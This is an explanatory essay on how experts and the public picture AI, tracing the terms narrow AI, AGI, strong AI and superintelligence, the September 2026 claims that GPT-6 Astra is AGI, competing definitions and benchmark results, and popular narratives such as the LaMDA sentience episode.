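# General intelligence or narrow algorithm: how experts and the public picture AI

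## Narrow AI, general AI and what a mental model is

An interviewer asks two people whether artificial intelligence (AI) worries them. The first thinks of the credit-scoring program that led a lender to reject her loan application last year. The second thinks of a machine that may one day outthink the people who made it. Both say yes, so the interviewer records the same answer for each. Yet a law on credit scoring would not address the second person's worry, and the first person would still be worried even if superhuman machines were proved impossible.

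Artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do what seems to take intelligence in people, and the term also refers to the machines themselves. Since the 1950s, it has covered both programs for a particular job and the prospect of a machine with the whole range of human abilities. Some of the disagreement about AI, among experts as well as the public, comes from people having different kinds of machine in mind. But two people who both mean the future machine can still disagree about how near it is and how bad it would be.

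### The basic terms

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that turns an input into an output. In the simplest kind of credit scoring, a person writes the whole procedure. Every applicant starts at 600 points, loses 40 for each missed payment, gains 10 for each year in the same job, and is refused a loan if the total is below 580. An applicant with two missed payments and three years in the job scores 550 and is refused.

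In machine learning, a training procedure sets those numbers, rather than a person. The programmer supplies records of past loans and a formula with blanks in it, such as score = a + b × (missed payments) + c × (years in job). The procedure tries values for a, b and c, measures how badly the resulting scores predict the defaults in the records, and adjusts the values slightly to reduce the error, repeating this until the error stops falling. The penalty for a missed payment therefore comes from the data and reflects any flaws in it.

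A large language model (LLM) is built on the same idea, but with billions of blanks instead of three and a vast amount of text in place of the loan records. It is trained to predict how a passage continues. LLMs are the basis of today's chatbots and of agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act on their own.

Narrow AI is a system built for one task or a few related ones, such as filtering spam, scoring credit or playing chess. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches or exceeds people on most or all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is a system far more capable than the best people in almost every field.

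These three terms combine how many kinds of task a system can do with how well it does them, and the two can vary separately. *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser's September 2026 magazine article on how the meaning of AGI has shifted, gives the examples of a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first LLMs, which were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice president whom Musser interviewed, judges by breadth alone and concludes that AGI arrived when machines acquired language. The definition above also requires human-level performance, which the early models plainly lacked in most fields.

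LLMs do not fit neatly into the definition of narrow AI. Engineers train them on a single task, predicting the next word, just as they might train a chess engine on chess. But predicting the next word of a legal brief or a chemistry textbook takes some knowledge of law or chemistry as well as grammar, so learning this one task involves learning many others.

There are competing definitions of AGI and competing tests for it, with no agreement on either. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) quotes the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This includes autonomy and the labour market, neither of which is part of the usual definition. The paper also quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, as having no "one-sentence, pithy definition". After OpenAI released its model GPT-6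 Astra, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, both said in September 2026 that AGI was here. Neither gave a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

A mental model is a person's idea of what a thing is, how it works and what it will do. Someone who thinks a thermostat works like a tap will turn it to the maximum in a cold room, expecting the room to heat up faster. It won't, because the thermostat only sets the temperature at which the heating switches off, but turning it up makes sense given that person's mental model. Similarly, someone who thinks a chatbot is a search engine will assume it has looked up its answers.

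An imaginary is a picture of a technology and its future that a group or institution shares. Masayoshi Son of SoftBank described one in January 2025, when President Trump appeared with him and the heads of OpenAI and Oracle to announce a programme of investment in AI infrastructure. Son said that AGI was coming "very, very soon", that superintelligence would follow, and that this was the beginning of "our golden age". Such an imaginary can lead people to invest a great deal of money before anyone has settled what its terms mean.

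### Three questions in one picture

A person's picture of AI usually includes a view of what AI is now, what it will become, and what about it deserves attention first. People rarely state these views separately, and listeners tend to guess the other two from the one they hear.

The guesses can easily be wrong. An official at a financial regulator might regard today's chatbots as impressive autocomplete, yet expect machines to outdo people at nearly everything within her lifetime. She might also spend her working week on credit scores, because bad scores are keeping people from getting loans now and she can do something about it. Any one of her answers could change without the other two changing. She might decide that chatbots are already a form of general intelligence and go on auditing credit scores, or she might keep both her views of the technology and move to an office that prepares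 for superintelligence.

Real people combine the answers in ways that are just as hard to guess. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who did much to spread the term AGI, told Musser that Astra was faster than him but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Yet he has expected for decades that machines will surpass people, and he calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

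Hanna and Bender answer all three questions together. They hold that AGI "does not refer to any particular imminent technology", that talk of it helps technology companies escape accountability while they collect billions in investment and public money, and that attention should go to the companies' conduct. Their view of AGI supports their focus on conduct, because if the promised machine is a sales pitch, the promise is no reason to hand over public funds. But the case for examining the companies' conduct doesn't depend on that view, since someone who expected AGI within five years would have at least as much reason to ask who was paying for it and who would be accountable for the results.

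### A general ambition and specialised programs

The field's founding document was mostly about general intelligence, rather than narrow tasks such as credit scoring. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) outlined a two-month study by ten men at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. They started from the conjecture that any feature of intelligence can, in principle, be described so precisely that a machine could simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves, and they thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on one or more of these in a single summer. They conceded that the computers of the day might be too slow, but thought the main obstacle was that people did not yet know how to write the programs.

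Tewari (2026) recounts in *Why Rebranding AI as “Superintelligence” is Dumb* that John McCarthy chose the name "artificial intelligence" to set the new work apart from cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's study of control and communication in animals and machines. British researchers kept using "machine intelligence" for years, and McCarthy later thought it was the better term. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon preferred "complex information processing", though Simon eventually admitted it could not compete. Arthur Samuel, another pioneer, worried that "artificial" made the research sound phony.

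Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, but this did not happen. By the early 1970s funding agencies had grown doubtful and were pressing researchers for useful applications. After a second round of high hopes collapsed in the late 1980s, many in the field avoided talking about human-level machines at all. AI gained commercial success and academic respectability in the 1990s through work on separate, well-defined problems such as speech recognition and product recommendation. Most of the field was by then building specialised programs, but it kept the name "artificial intelligence", which stood for the general ambition. An outsider who heard the name could reasonably picture either a general intelligence or a specialised program.

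### Searle's strong and weak AI

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, the Berkeley philosopher John Searle (1980) distinguished "weak AI" from "strong AI", and people have confused this distinction with the one between narrow and general AI ever since. Weak AI was the view that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, useful for stating hypotheses exactly and testing them. Strong AI was the view that a computer with the right program "really is a mind" and literally understands things. Searle had no objection to weak AI, but he named strong AI in order to refute it.

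Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but a human reader will answer that he didn't. The program could give the same answer because it held a representation of what people generally know about restaurants. Supporters of strong AI claimed that the program understood the story and that its workings explained how people understand stories.

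Searle replied with a thought experiment now known as the Chinese room. He imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and a set of rules in English. He follows the rules to hand back certain symbols in response to others, going only by their shapes. Unknown to him, the people outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he hands back his answers. With practice, his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He is doing everything a computer does when it runs the program, but he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running the program cannot be enough for understanding, whether a person or a machine runs it.

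Critics at Berkeley objected that the man is only one part of a system that includes the rules and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The entire system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. A critic can say that he now contains two systems, one of which understands Chinese without the other knowing it. Searle answers that the Chinese system knows only which squiggle follows which, and he accuses his critics of assuming what they ought to prove. It isn't obvious that he avoids this mistake himself, since the dispute is about whether the right kind of symbol-handling could amount to understanding.

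The dispute over strong AI is about whether a program understands, not how many tasks it can do. Schank's program was narrow, but it was still a fair test case because the question was whether it understood the few stories it could handle. Searle says that his argument applies to any other program that simulates human thinking. By his reasoning, a machine could do every job in the economy better than any person and still have no mind, which would make it AGI without showing that strong AI is right. A program that understood restaurant stories and could do nothing else would have proved strong AI right.

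Later writers merged the two distinctions. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" for roughly what people now call AGI, with "narrow AI" as its opposite, and many writers since have treated "weak" and "narrow" as synonyms. The confusion persists with the newer term. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that some people who say AGI are really asking "does it have a soul or is it conscious?" As a result, someone who denies that a chatbot understands anything may seem to be denying that it can do much, and a list of its abilities may be taken as a claim that it has a mind.

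### How AGI got its name

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" goes back at least to a paper about war. Gubrud (1997), in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, warned that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an arms race too fast for deterrence to hold. Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, needed a term for something that did not yet exist. Computers were already replacing human brains in many lines of work, he wrote, but the missing ingredient was "a general replacement for the human brain". He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that:

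- rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed;
- can acquire general knowledge and reason with it;
- can serve in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence.

His examples range from managing a mine to planning a battle. He added that such systems need not be conscious as long as they could take over the work, which set Searle's question aside.

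Gubrud's priorities also show how much a person's agenda can differ from their forecast. He expected computers to overtake brains, on a per-cost basis, within a few decades. But the arms control step he thought most important at the time, apart from continued nuclear disarmament, was a treaty against weapons in orbit.

The phrase "artificial general intelligence" became popular only after it was coined a second time, an event Goertzel describes as undramatic in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to building AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too provocative, so Goertzel emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it but liked the other suggestions less. He learned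 only some years later that Gubrud had already used the phrase.

The Dartmouth proposal used "artificial intelligence" to mean something general, but by the 1990s the term had come to stand for the specialised work that most researchers did. Goertzel told Musser that anyone who even talked about building machines that really think was taken for "a nutcase". The new term "AGI" helped the few who still wanted to build such machines find one another. They held a workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006 and the first AGI conference in Memphis in 2008, and the conference has met every year since.

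Goertzel gives two reasons for not choosing the term "strong AI". First, its opposite is "weak AI", which seemed needlessly insulting to people who had built systems that were very good at what they did, such as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Second, "strong AI" already had Searle's meaning in philosophy. Goertzel summarises that meaning slightly inaccurately, as Searle's hypothesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind should be assumed to have one. Searle rejected that idea, and the view he was attacking concerned having the right program, with behaviour serving only as evidence.

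Goertzel also had doubts about the new phrase. He notes that no real system will ever be totally general, since each will be better at some kinds of problem than others, and that nobody has a fully clear idea of what intelligence is. He liked that the phrase echoed the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. But the echo may also mislead, because it suggests a single quantity that a machine has more or less of, when a machine might be superb at chess and hopeless at stories.

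### Superintelligence, and a government's use of the word

The idea of a machine well beyond human ability is older than the term AGI. In the 1960s, the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass people in all intellectual activities. Good thought such a machine could design even better ones, setting off an "intelligence explosion". According to Tewari, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the word "superintelligence" to a wide audience, using it to mean a hypothetical level of ability far above that of humans.

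In the United States, the word now has a much wider official meaning. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". Federal agencies must now write "Super Intelligence", or SI, in everything except statutory documents. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order uses the definition of AI already in US law, which includes any machine-based system that can pursue objectives set by people and "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The new name therefore covers credit-scoring programs as well as unusually capable systems, and in federal documents it would apply to what both people in the interview are worried about.

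Trump complained that the "artificial" in the old name sounds fake, as Samuel did in the early days of the field. The objection to the new name is that it takes away a word the discussion needs. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, compared the change to renaming biology "eternal life technologies". He told the journal *Nature*, in remarks that Tewari quotes, that the term would lose its meaning if it caught on, "because AI systems are not superhuman in all relevant dimensions".

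So far the change has been patchy. Giella found that some federal departments use both terms on their websites, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic member of Congress, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for LLMs that approach or reach superintelligence. Congress would then use the term in roughly Bostrom's sense, while the executive branch would use nearly the same word for spam filters.

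### The AI effect

The meaning of "AI" has also shifted without anyone deliberately changing it. Researchers have long complained that people stop calling a technique AI once it works, a pattern known as the AI effect. Programs that read printed characters, find the shortest route across a city or recognise speech all grew out of AI research, but most people who use them now think of them as ordinary software.

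The evidence that the field keeps redrawing the boundary between human and machine consists of examples, but there are many of them. Musser describes this happening after programs beat people at chess and Go, and again after chatbots appeared, each time so as to keep the two apart. AI researchers often see this as an unfair refusal to give machines credit. A more charitable reading is that the field learned something about chess. People once thought that playing it well would require something like general intelligence, but Deep Blue played better than any person and could do nothing else, so it was sensible to conclude that chess had been a poor test. It is much less clear whether the same reasoning applies to conversation, because a system that can talk about anything has a breadth that no chess program had.

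If people stop calling spam filters and route planners "AI" as soon as they become reliable, the term will bring to mind only systems that are new, unreliable or still to come. A person could then use a dozen narrow AI systems in a day and sincerely say they had used none.

Posch (2026), in *But Just What Is This ‘Artificial Intelligence’?*, points out that sellers who once called a product "smart" or "intelligent" now promote it as AI. Leading laboratories have stopped defending the boundary between human and machine and are trying, as Musser puts it, to "collapse the distinction".

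## Whether today's systems are still narrow

Until about 2024, introductions to AI usually told readers that every existing system was narrow and that general AI was hypothetical. Nobody disputed this for chess engines or spam filters. For language models, people could defend it with a short argument:

1. A system that works in only one domain is narrow.
2. A language model works only in language.
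3. Language is one domain.
4. So a language model is narrow.

The premise that language is one domain was weak from the start. Contracts, mathematical proofs and computer programs are all text, but nobody would call someone who could write all three a specialist in text. The premise has some basis in people, for whom language is a distinct faculty. Musser notes that brain damage can take away someone's speech and leave them able to do mathematics, play chess and compose music. But Agüera y Arcas told him that LLMs have no clean separation between language and reasoning. Agüera y Arcas goes further and calls language "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a way into a much broader range of abilities.

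The premise that language models work only in language was roughly true of early models but no longer is. GPT-6 Astra operates ordinary software directly. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) lists tasks OpenAI says it can do, such as laying out a printed circuit board, animating a car's transmission and filling out a draft tax return. GPT-6 Astra also helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. Counting all of this as language because a computer handles it as symbols would preserve the premise, but then one "domain" would include most office work, and calling a system narrow would tell us very little about what it can't do.

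Hanna and Bender give a different reason for calling today's systems narrow. They describe a chatbot as a program "proficient at one thing", predicting words from other words. But training on one task can produce many abilities. Natural selection favours only traits that help leave descendants, yet it produced humans, who can do algebra. Chatbots are also no longer trained only to predict words. OpenAI says on its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, that it also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for results, such as writing a program that passes its tests.

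Some of today's AI systems are not narrow. That doesn't make them AGI, because a system can work in many fields without matching people in most of them.

### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, and Greg Brockman ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". According to Axios, he said he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He was vaguer in an interview recorded before the launch, Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, where he called AGI "this blurry thing". He said OpenAI had originally expected a moment that everyone would recognise, but it hadn't happened that way. He thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. This is a weaker claim than "Astra is AGI", and it is hard to refute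 without knowing where most people's thresholds are.

Three days later, Jensen Huang wrote more bluntly on X, "AGI has arrived." Fortune (2026) reports that he credited training on 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, after deleting a post that gave the number as 300,000. He also promised 400,000 more, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns.

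The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry's claims, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang plainly did, since Nvidia sells the chips, but that doesn't make him wrong. Marcus's more damaging complaint, quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, is that Huang offered "no evidence and no definitions". Without a definition, nobody can check the claim. Huang has also used the term loosely. In 2024 he said AGI might be five years away if it meant passing almost any exam designed for people. In March 2026, six months before Astra, he told a podcaster that he thought we had already achieved it. Wu Jiangfeng's Chinese analysis of the dispute, *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("How will we know AGI has really arrived?", 2026), reports both remarks.

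Two Australian specialists also rejected the claims, for reasons that are hard to reconcile. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities. He offered to eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. This standard is very strict, because one such failure would disqualify a machine that outperformed people at everything else. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected that no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge Astra against. If she is right, Walsh can't show that Astra falls short of AGI any more than Brockman can show that it qualifies.

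The AGI Society tried to fill the gap the executives had left by checking Astra against tests that researchers had already published. For some, including Turing's imitation game, it had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. Another of the tests is the coffee test, which Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes as entering a stranger's home and making a pot of coffee. A model without a body fails this test, however intelligent it is. The society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. OpenAI had just announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, but a stronger internal model produced it and Astra only helped to formalise and verify it.

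Its list includes ten tasks proposed by Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage, who would take success at eight as strong evidence of generality. Forrester complains that several of the ten look more like tests of superintelligence, and that critics who rely on them are raising the standard after the fact. The complaint is somewhat fair in the case of Marcus, who had already helped develop a less demanding definition, but Brockman and Huang had set no standard.

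### Four definitions, applied to Astra

OpenAI's charter sets an economic standard that combines breadth, performance and autonomy: highly autonomous systems must outdo people at most valuable work. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, would bear on this standard, but OpenAI reported no GDPval result for Astra, according to EconoTimes (2026). The results it did report are mixed. Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which resembles ordinary office procedures.

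In a later, more direct trial, the research organisation Epoch AI gave tasks from its own work to six models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and the updated GPT-6.2 Astra. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. One organisation is a small sample of the economy, but these models ought to do well at computer-based research, so it is hard to believe that they already outperform people at most valuable work.

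The charter's threshold for AGI also depends on what counts as economically valuable, which Johnson points out varies with wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. If the price of translation collapsed, the threshold could move without any machine getting better or worse.

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI*, from 2023, rates performance and breadth separately instead of setting a single threshold. It has five levels of performance (emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman) and treats autonomy as a further question. "Emerging" means about as good as an unskilled person, and "competent" means at least as good as the median skilled adult. The first ChatGPT already counted as emerging AGI on this scheme, so Astra certainly does. Whether Astra is competent across most tasks is much less clear. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level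 mathematics problems, which is far beyond most skilled adults, but the office results don't suggest similar ability. Wu reports that DeepMind followed up in March 2026 with a list of ten faculties to test, including attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition. DeepMind plans to compare each model with a representative sample of people, using unpublished questions.

The third definition comes from *A Definition of AGI* (2025), in which Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They adapt psychologists' tests of human intelligence, divide them into ten areas such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and give each area up to 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 scored 10 in mathematics, up from GPT-4's 4, and 7 in reasoning, up from 0, but both models scored 0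 for storing long-term memories.

That zero has caused most of the argument about the method. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new between sessions can be called generally intelligent, whatever its total score. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) makes a related objection, that adding up the areas lets a high score in one hide a zero in another. If you multiplied the ten scores and took the tenth root, instead of adding them, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero.

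Astra's result would depend partly on what counts as memory. Today's agents write notes to themselves and read them later. Reynolds regards such workarounds as faking persistence. Brockman told Stratechery that it is a detail whether a memory sits in the model's internal numbers or on a scratchpad, as long as the system learns and adapts. Both positions are reasonable, and people would disagree in much the same way about a person with amnesia who keeps an excellent diary. The profile also leaves out autonomy. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), the definition leaves unclear whether performing well when prompted is enough.

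The fourth definition comes from François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests. A system can be good at a task because its makers trained it on that task, so Chollet looks at how efficiently it learns new skills. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra looks strongest on this definition, though its score needs some explanation.

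### Why Astra has two scores on one test

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. To set a human baseline, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public who were not selected for skill at puzzles.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the same model had a best score of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. The harness is the software that shows the model the state of the game and passes its moves back.

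A language model by itself keeps no memory between requests, so the harness has to send it the information it needs before every move. Astra also reasons privately before it acts. In the standard harness, this reasoning is lost by the next move, except for what the model saved in its notes. In the other harness, the provider adapter, OpenAI's software keeps the reasoning available for the next move and condenses the record when it gets too long.

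OpenAI had noticed the problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI explains in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the harness used at the time discarded Sol's reasoning after each action and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters, so Sol had to work out the game again every turn. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, while Sol produced about a sixth as much output.

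ARC Prize's runs with Astra fit this account. In the standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on how much reasoning effort the testers allowed. With the adapter, it ranged only from 96.7%, with reasoning effort set to "none", to 99.9%. Thinking harder about each move apparently matters much less when the system can keep what it has already worked out.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the gap as a reason to distrust the higher figure. The gap is a good reason not to compare 99.9% with the 7.8% that Sol had scored in the old harness, but the adapter adds no information about the games. It returns the model's own earlier thoughts, and the human players also had access to their own. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness because it treats every company's models alike, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve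 the games that way. The lower score is the better guide to the model alone, but the higher score better reflects the system people actually use.

With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. By that measure, it learned these games more efficiently than people. It compares less well on cost, since the 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000, while the human players cost about $13 per game attempted. It also compares less well on the amount of training. The AGI researcher Joscha Bach told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than us and still learn better. ARC Prize says it isn't claiming Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and the real world often has neither.

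Newer models have narrowed the gap between the setups but not closed it. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with the adapter in November 2026 and 70.3% without it, and that Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness with 81.2%. Other models that can also talk about anything do far worse. ARC Prize's *Results* lists an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 94.5% on the original ARC-AGI-1 but 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3.

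A good score on such a test doesn't guarantee breadth either. Faisal mentions a program that was trained from scratch and scored 35.7% on the public version of ARC-AGI-2 with only 76 million parameters, tiny by LLM standards. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

### Does "AGI" refer to anything?

Hanna and Bender would probably think all this testing misses the point. They argue that people define AGI to suit their own purposes, and that the term mainly serves to inspire awe. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, similarly says that companies took up the term in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has partly agreed. Information Age quotes him calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

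Hanna and Bender worry that promises about AGI replace plans. They cite, for example, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who said we shouldn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change. It is hard to hold anyone to a promise like that when nobody has said what would count as AGI.

But a vague word can still refer to something. People disagree about when a child becomes an adult, but there are adults. Each of the four definitions is also clear enough for us to judge, at least roughly, whether a particular model meets it. Hanna and Bender could answer that having four definitions makes things worse, because a company can announce AGI under whichever one its product meets. That seems right about the announcements, but it doesn't show that there is nothing to measure, and a machine that could do most people's jobs would matter whatever anyone called it.

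An earlier paper by Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), described a language model as a system that stitches together bits of language according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. It argued that readers find the result coherent because they are used to words coming from a mind.

Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this reasoning with a story in 2020. An octopus taps the cable between two people on separate islands and learns which messages tend to follow which, until it can impersonate one of them. Then a bear attacks the other, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never come across a stick, so it can't give a useful answer.

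The main reply is that predicting text well can require a model of whatever the text is about. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues tested this by training a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board inside the model, and when they altered it, the predicted moves changed to match. This was a toy case, but the ARC-AGI-3 games are a bit like the bear, in that the player faces an unfamiliar problem and can't rely on a remembered answer. ARC Prize found that Astra turned the games into compact notes on where objects were and how they interacted. Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit models of this kind. In a newsletter quoted on the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, he called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds them.

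This is hard to reconcile with calling Astra a parrot. But it doesn't show that Astra understands anything in Searle's sense, and a game made of coloured squares can't show whether it knows what a stick is. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) also warned about biased training text, the energy large models use and readers who trust fluent writing too much, and those warnings would hold even if language models understood every word.

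### More than one scale

People who call Astra general usually point to its breadth, and people who deny it often point to its mistakes. Both can be right, because a system can be very broad and still be unreliable. Suppose a system gets each step of a job right 98% of the time in any field. If a job has 50 steps and nothing catches the errors, the system will finish it without a mistake only about 36% of the time, which is too unreliable for running a payroll unsupervised.

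Autonomy is also separate from breadth. A thermostat runs by itself but does only one thing, while the first chatbots would discuss any subject but did nothing until someone typed. Autonomy also depends on what people allow. OpenAI restricted Astra's most powerful cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers, which limited what most users could do with the system without changing the model's abilities.

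Consciousness is separate from ability, as in Searle's dispute over strong AI, and none of the four definitions measures it. Some animals are very probably conscious but cannot do any of the work described in OpenAI's charter.

"Narrow" and "general" describe the range of tasks a system can do, and Astra can do far more kinds of tasks than a credit-scoring program. Someone deciding whether to let Astra file a tax return needs to know how often it makes mistakes and whether anyone will check its work, which they can't learn from either word.

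## Stories of humanlike machines and accounts of working software

Most people get much of their idea of AI from films about robots, headlines or conversations with chatbots, rather than from benchmark results. Bory, Natale and Katzenbach (2024), in *Strong and weak AI narratives*, divide such accounts into two groups. In strong AI narratives, AI has humanlike or superhuman faculties, as when someone reports that a chatbot has become conscious or predicts that machines will outthink everyone. Weak AI narratives describe how narrow systems work and what they do, as in a news report on a translation program's errors. "Weak" refers only to the kind of AI, and Bory and colleagues think these accounts matter more to users than the strong ones.

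The names come from Searle, whose "strong AI" was only about whether a program has a mind. Bory and colleagues also use "strong" for a machine that matches people at every intellectual task, so they give the same label to a chatbot that feels lonely and a machine that can do any job.

### Films, news reports and private beliefs

Many works of fiction contain strong narratives, but the division between strong and weak narratives doesn't exactly match the one between fiction and news. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which gave us the word "robot", manufactured workers rebel and destroy their masters. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018) traces such stories back to the *Iliad*, where the god Hephaestus has golden attendants with intelligence and voices. It also suggests that so many fictional machines look human partly because films need bodies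 on the screen and an actor can play a robot.

But fiction can also be about ordinary software. Steven Soderbergh's thriller *Kimi* (2022) follows a woman who corrects a voice assistant's mistakes for a living and hears what sounds like a violent crime in one of its recordings. The danger comes from people who want the recording kept quiet, so the plot doesn't need the assistant to think. Many episodes of the television series *Black Mirror* start from chatbots or weapons that exist or nearly do.

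News reports vary in the same way. According to Oxford University Press (2018), the press found a pilot model of Alan Turing's ACE computer "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb" when it went on show. This was a strong narrative about a machine that did arithmetic. An example of a weak narrative comes from *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), which mentions reports that police wrongly arrested a woman who was eight months pregnant because a facial recognition program had matched her to a carjacking suspect.

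Bory and colleagues also separate public accounts from the private ones people use to make sense of a system. One user of Replika, a companion chatbot, may believe that it has feelings, while another treats it as a program that imitates conversation. The two will probably use the same software quite differently. Private accounts can also be fiction, such as a parent's bedtime story about a homesick robot or a car that parks itself, but Bory and colleagues are mainly interested in private beliefs.

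Some stories, such as E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), are hard to classify. In Forster's story, people depend on a vast machine for everything and worship it until it breaks down. The machine has superhuman powers, but the story is mostly about relying too much on infrastructure.

### The engineer and LaMDA

In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, was testing the company's language model LaMDA for discriminatory and hateful speech. The testing involved long conversations, and during one of them he became convinced that LaMDA was sentient. He wrote to his colleagues that it kept expressing one desire, sometimes without prompting, which was to be known, heard and "respected as a person".

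Google dismissed Lemoine's claim. He then made the conversation public, breaking his non-disclosure agreement, and in June 2022 the *Washington Post* ran an article headlined "The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life". Google denied the claim again and fired him. Scientists and AI companies sided with Google, but by then newspapers and broadcasters were debating whether language models were turning into general AI.

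Lemoine claimed that LaMDA was sentient, which is close to Searle's question. He didn't say whether it could match people at most tasks. Bory and colleagues point this out, yet even they describe Google as denying that LaMDA had reached "forms of general AI". Claims of sentience and of general ability are easy to confuse when both are called strong AI.

His evidence was also weaker than it looked. People often write about wanting to be heard, so a model trained to continue human writing would probably produce such sentences whether or not it wanted anything. The conversation therefore gave little reason to think LaMDA had feelings, though it didn't prove that LaMDA had none.

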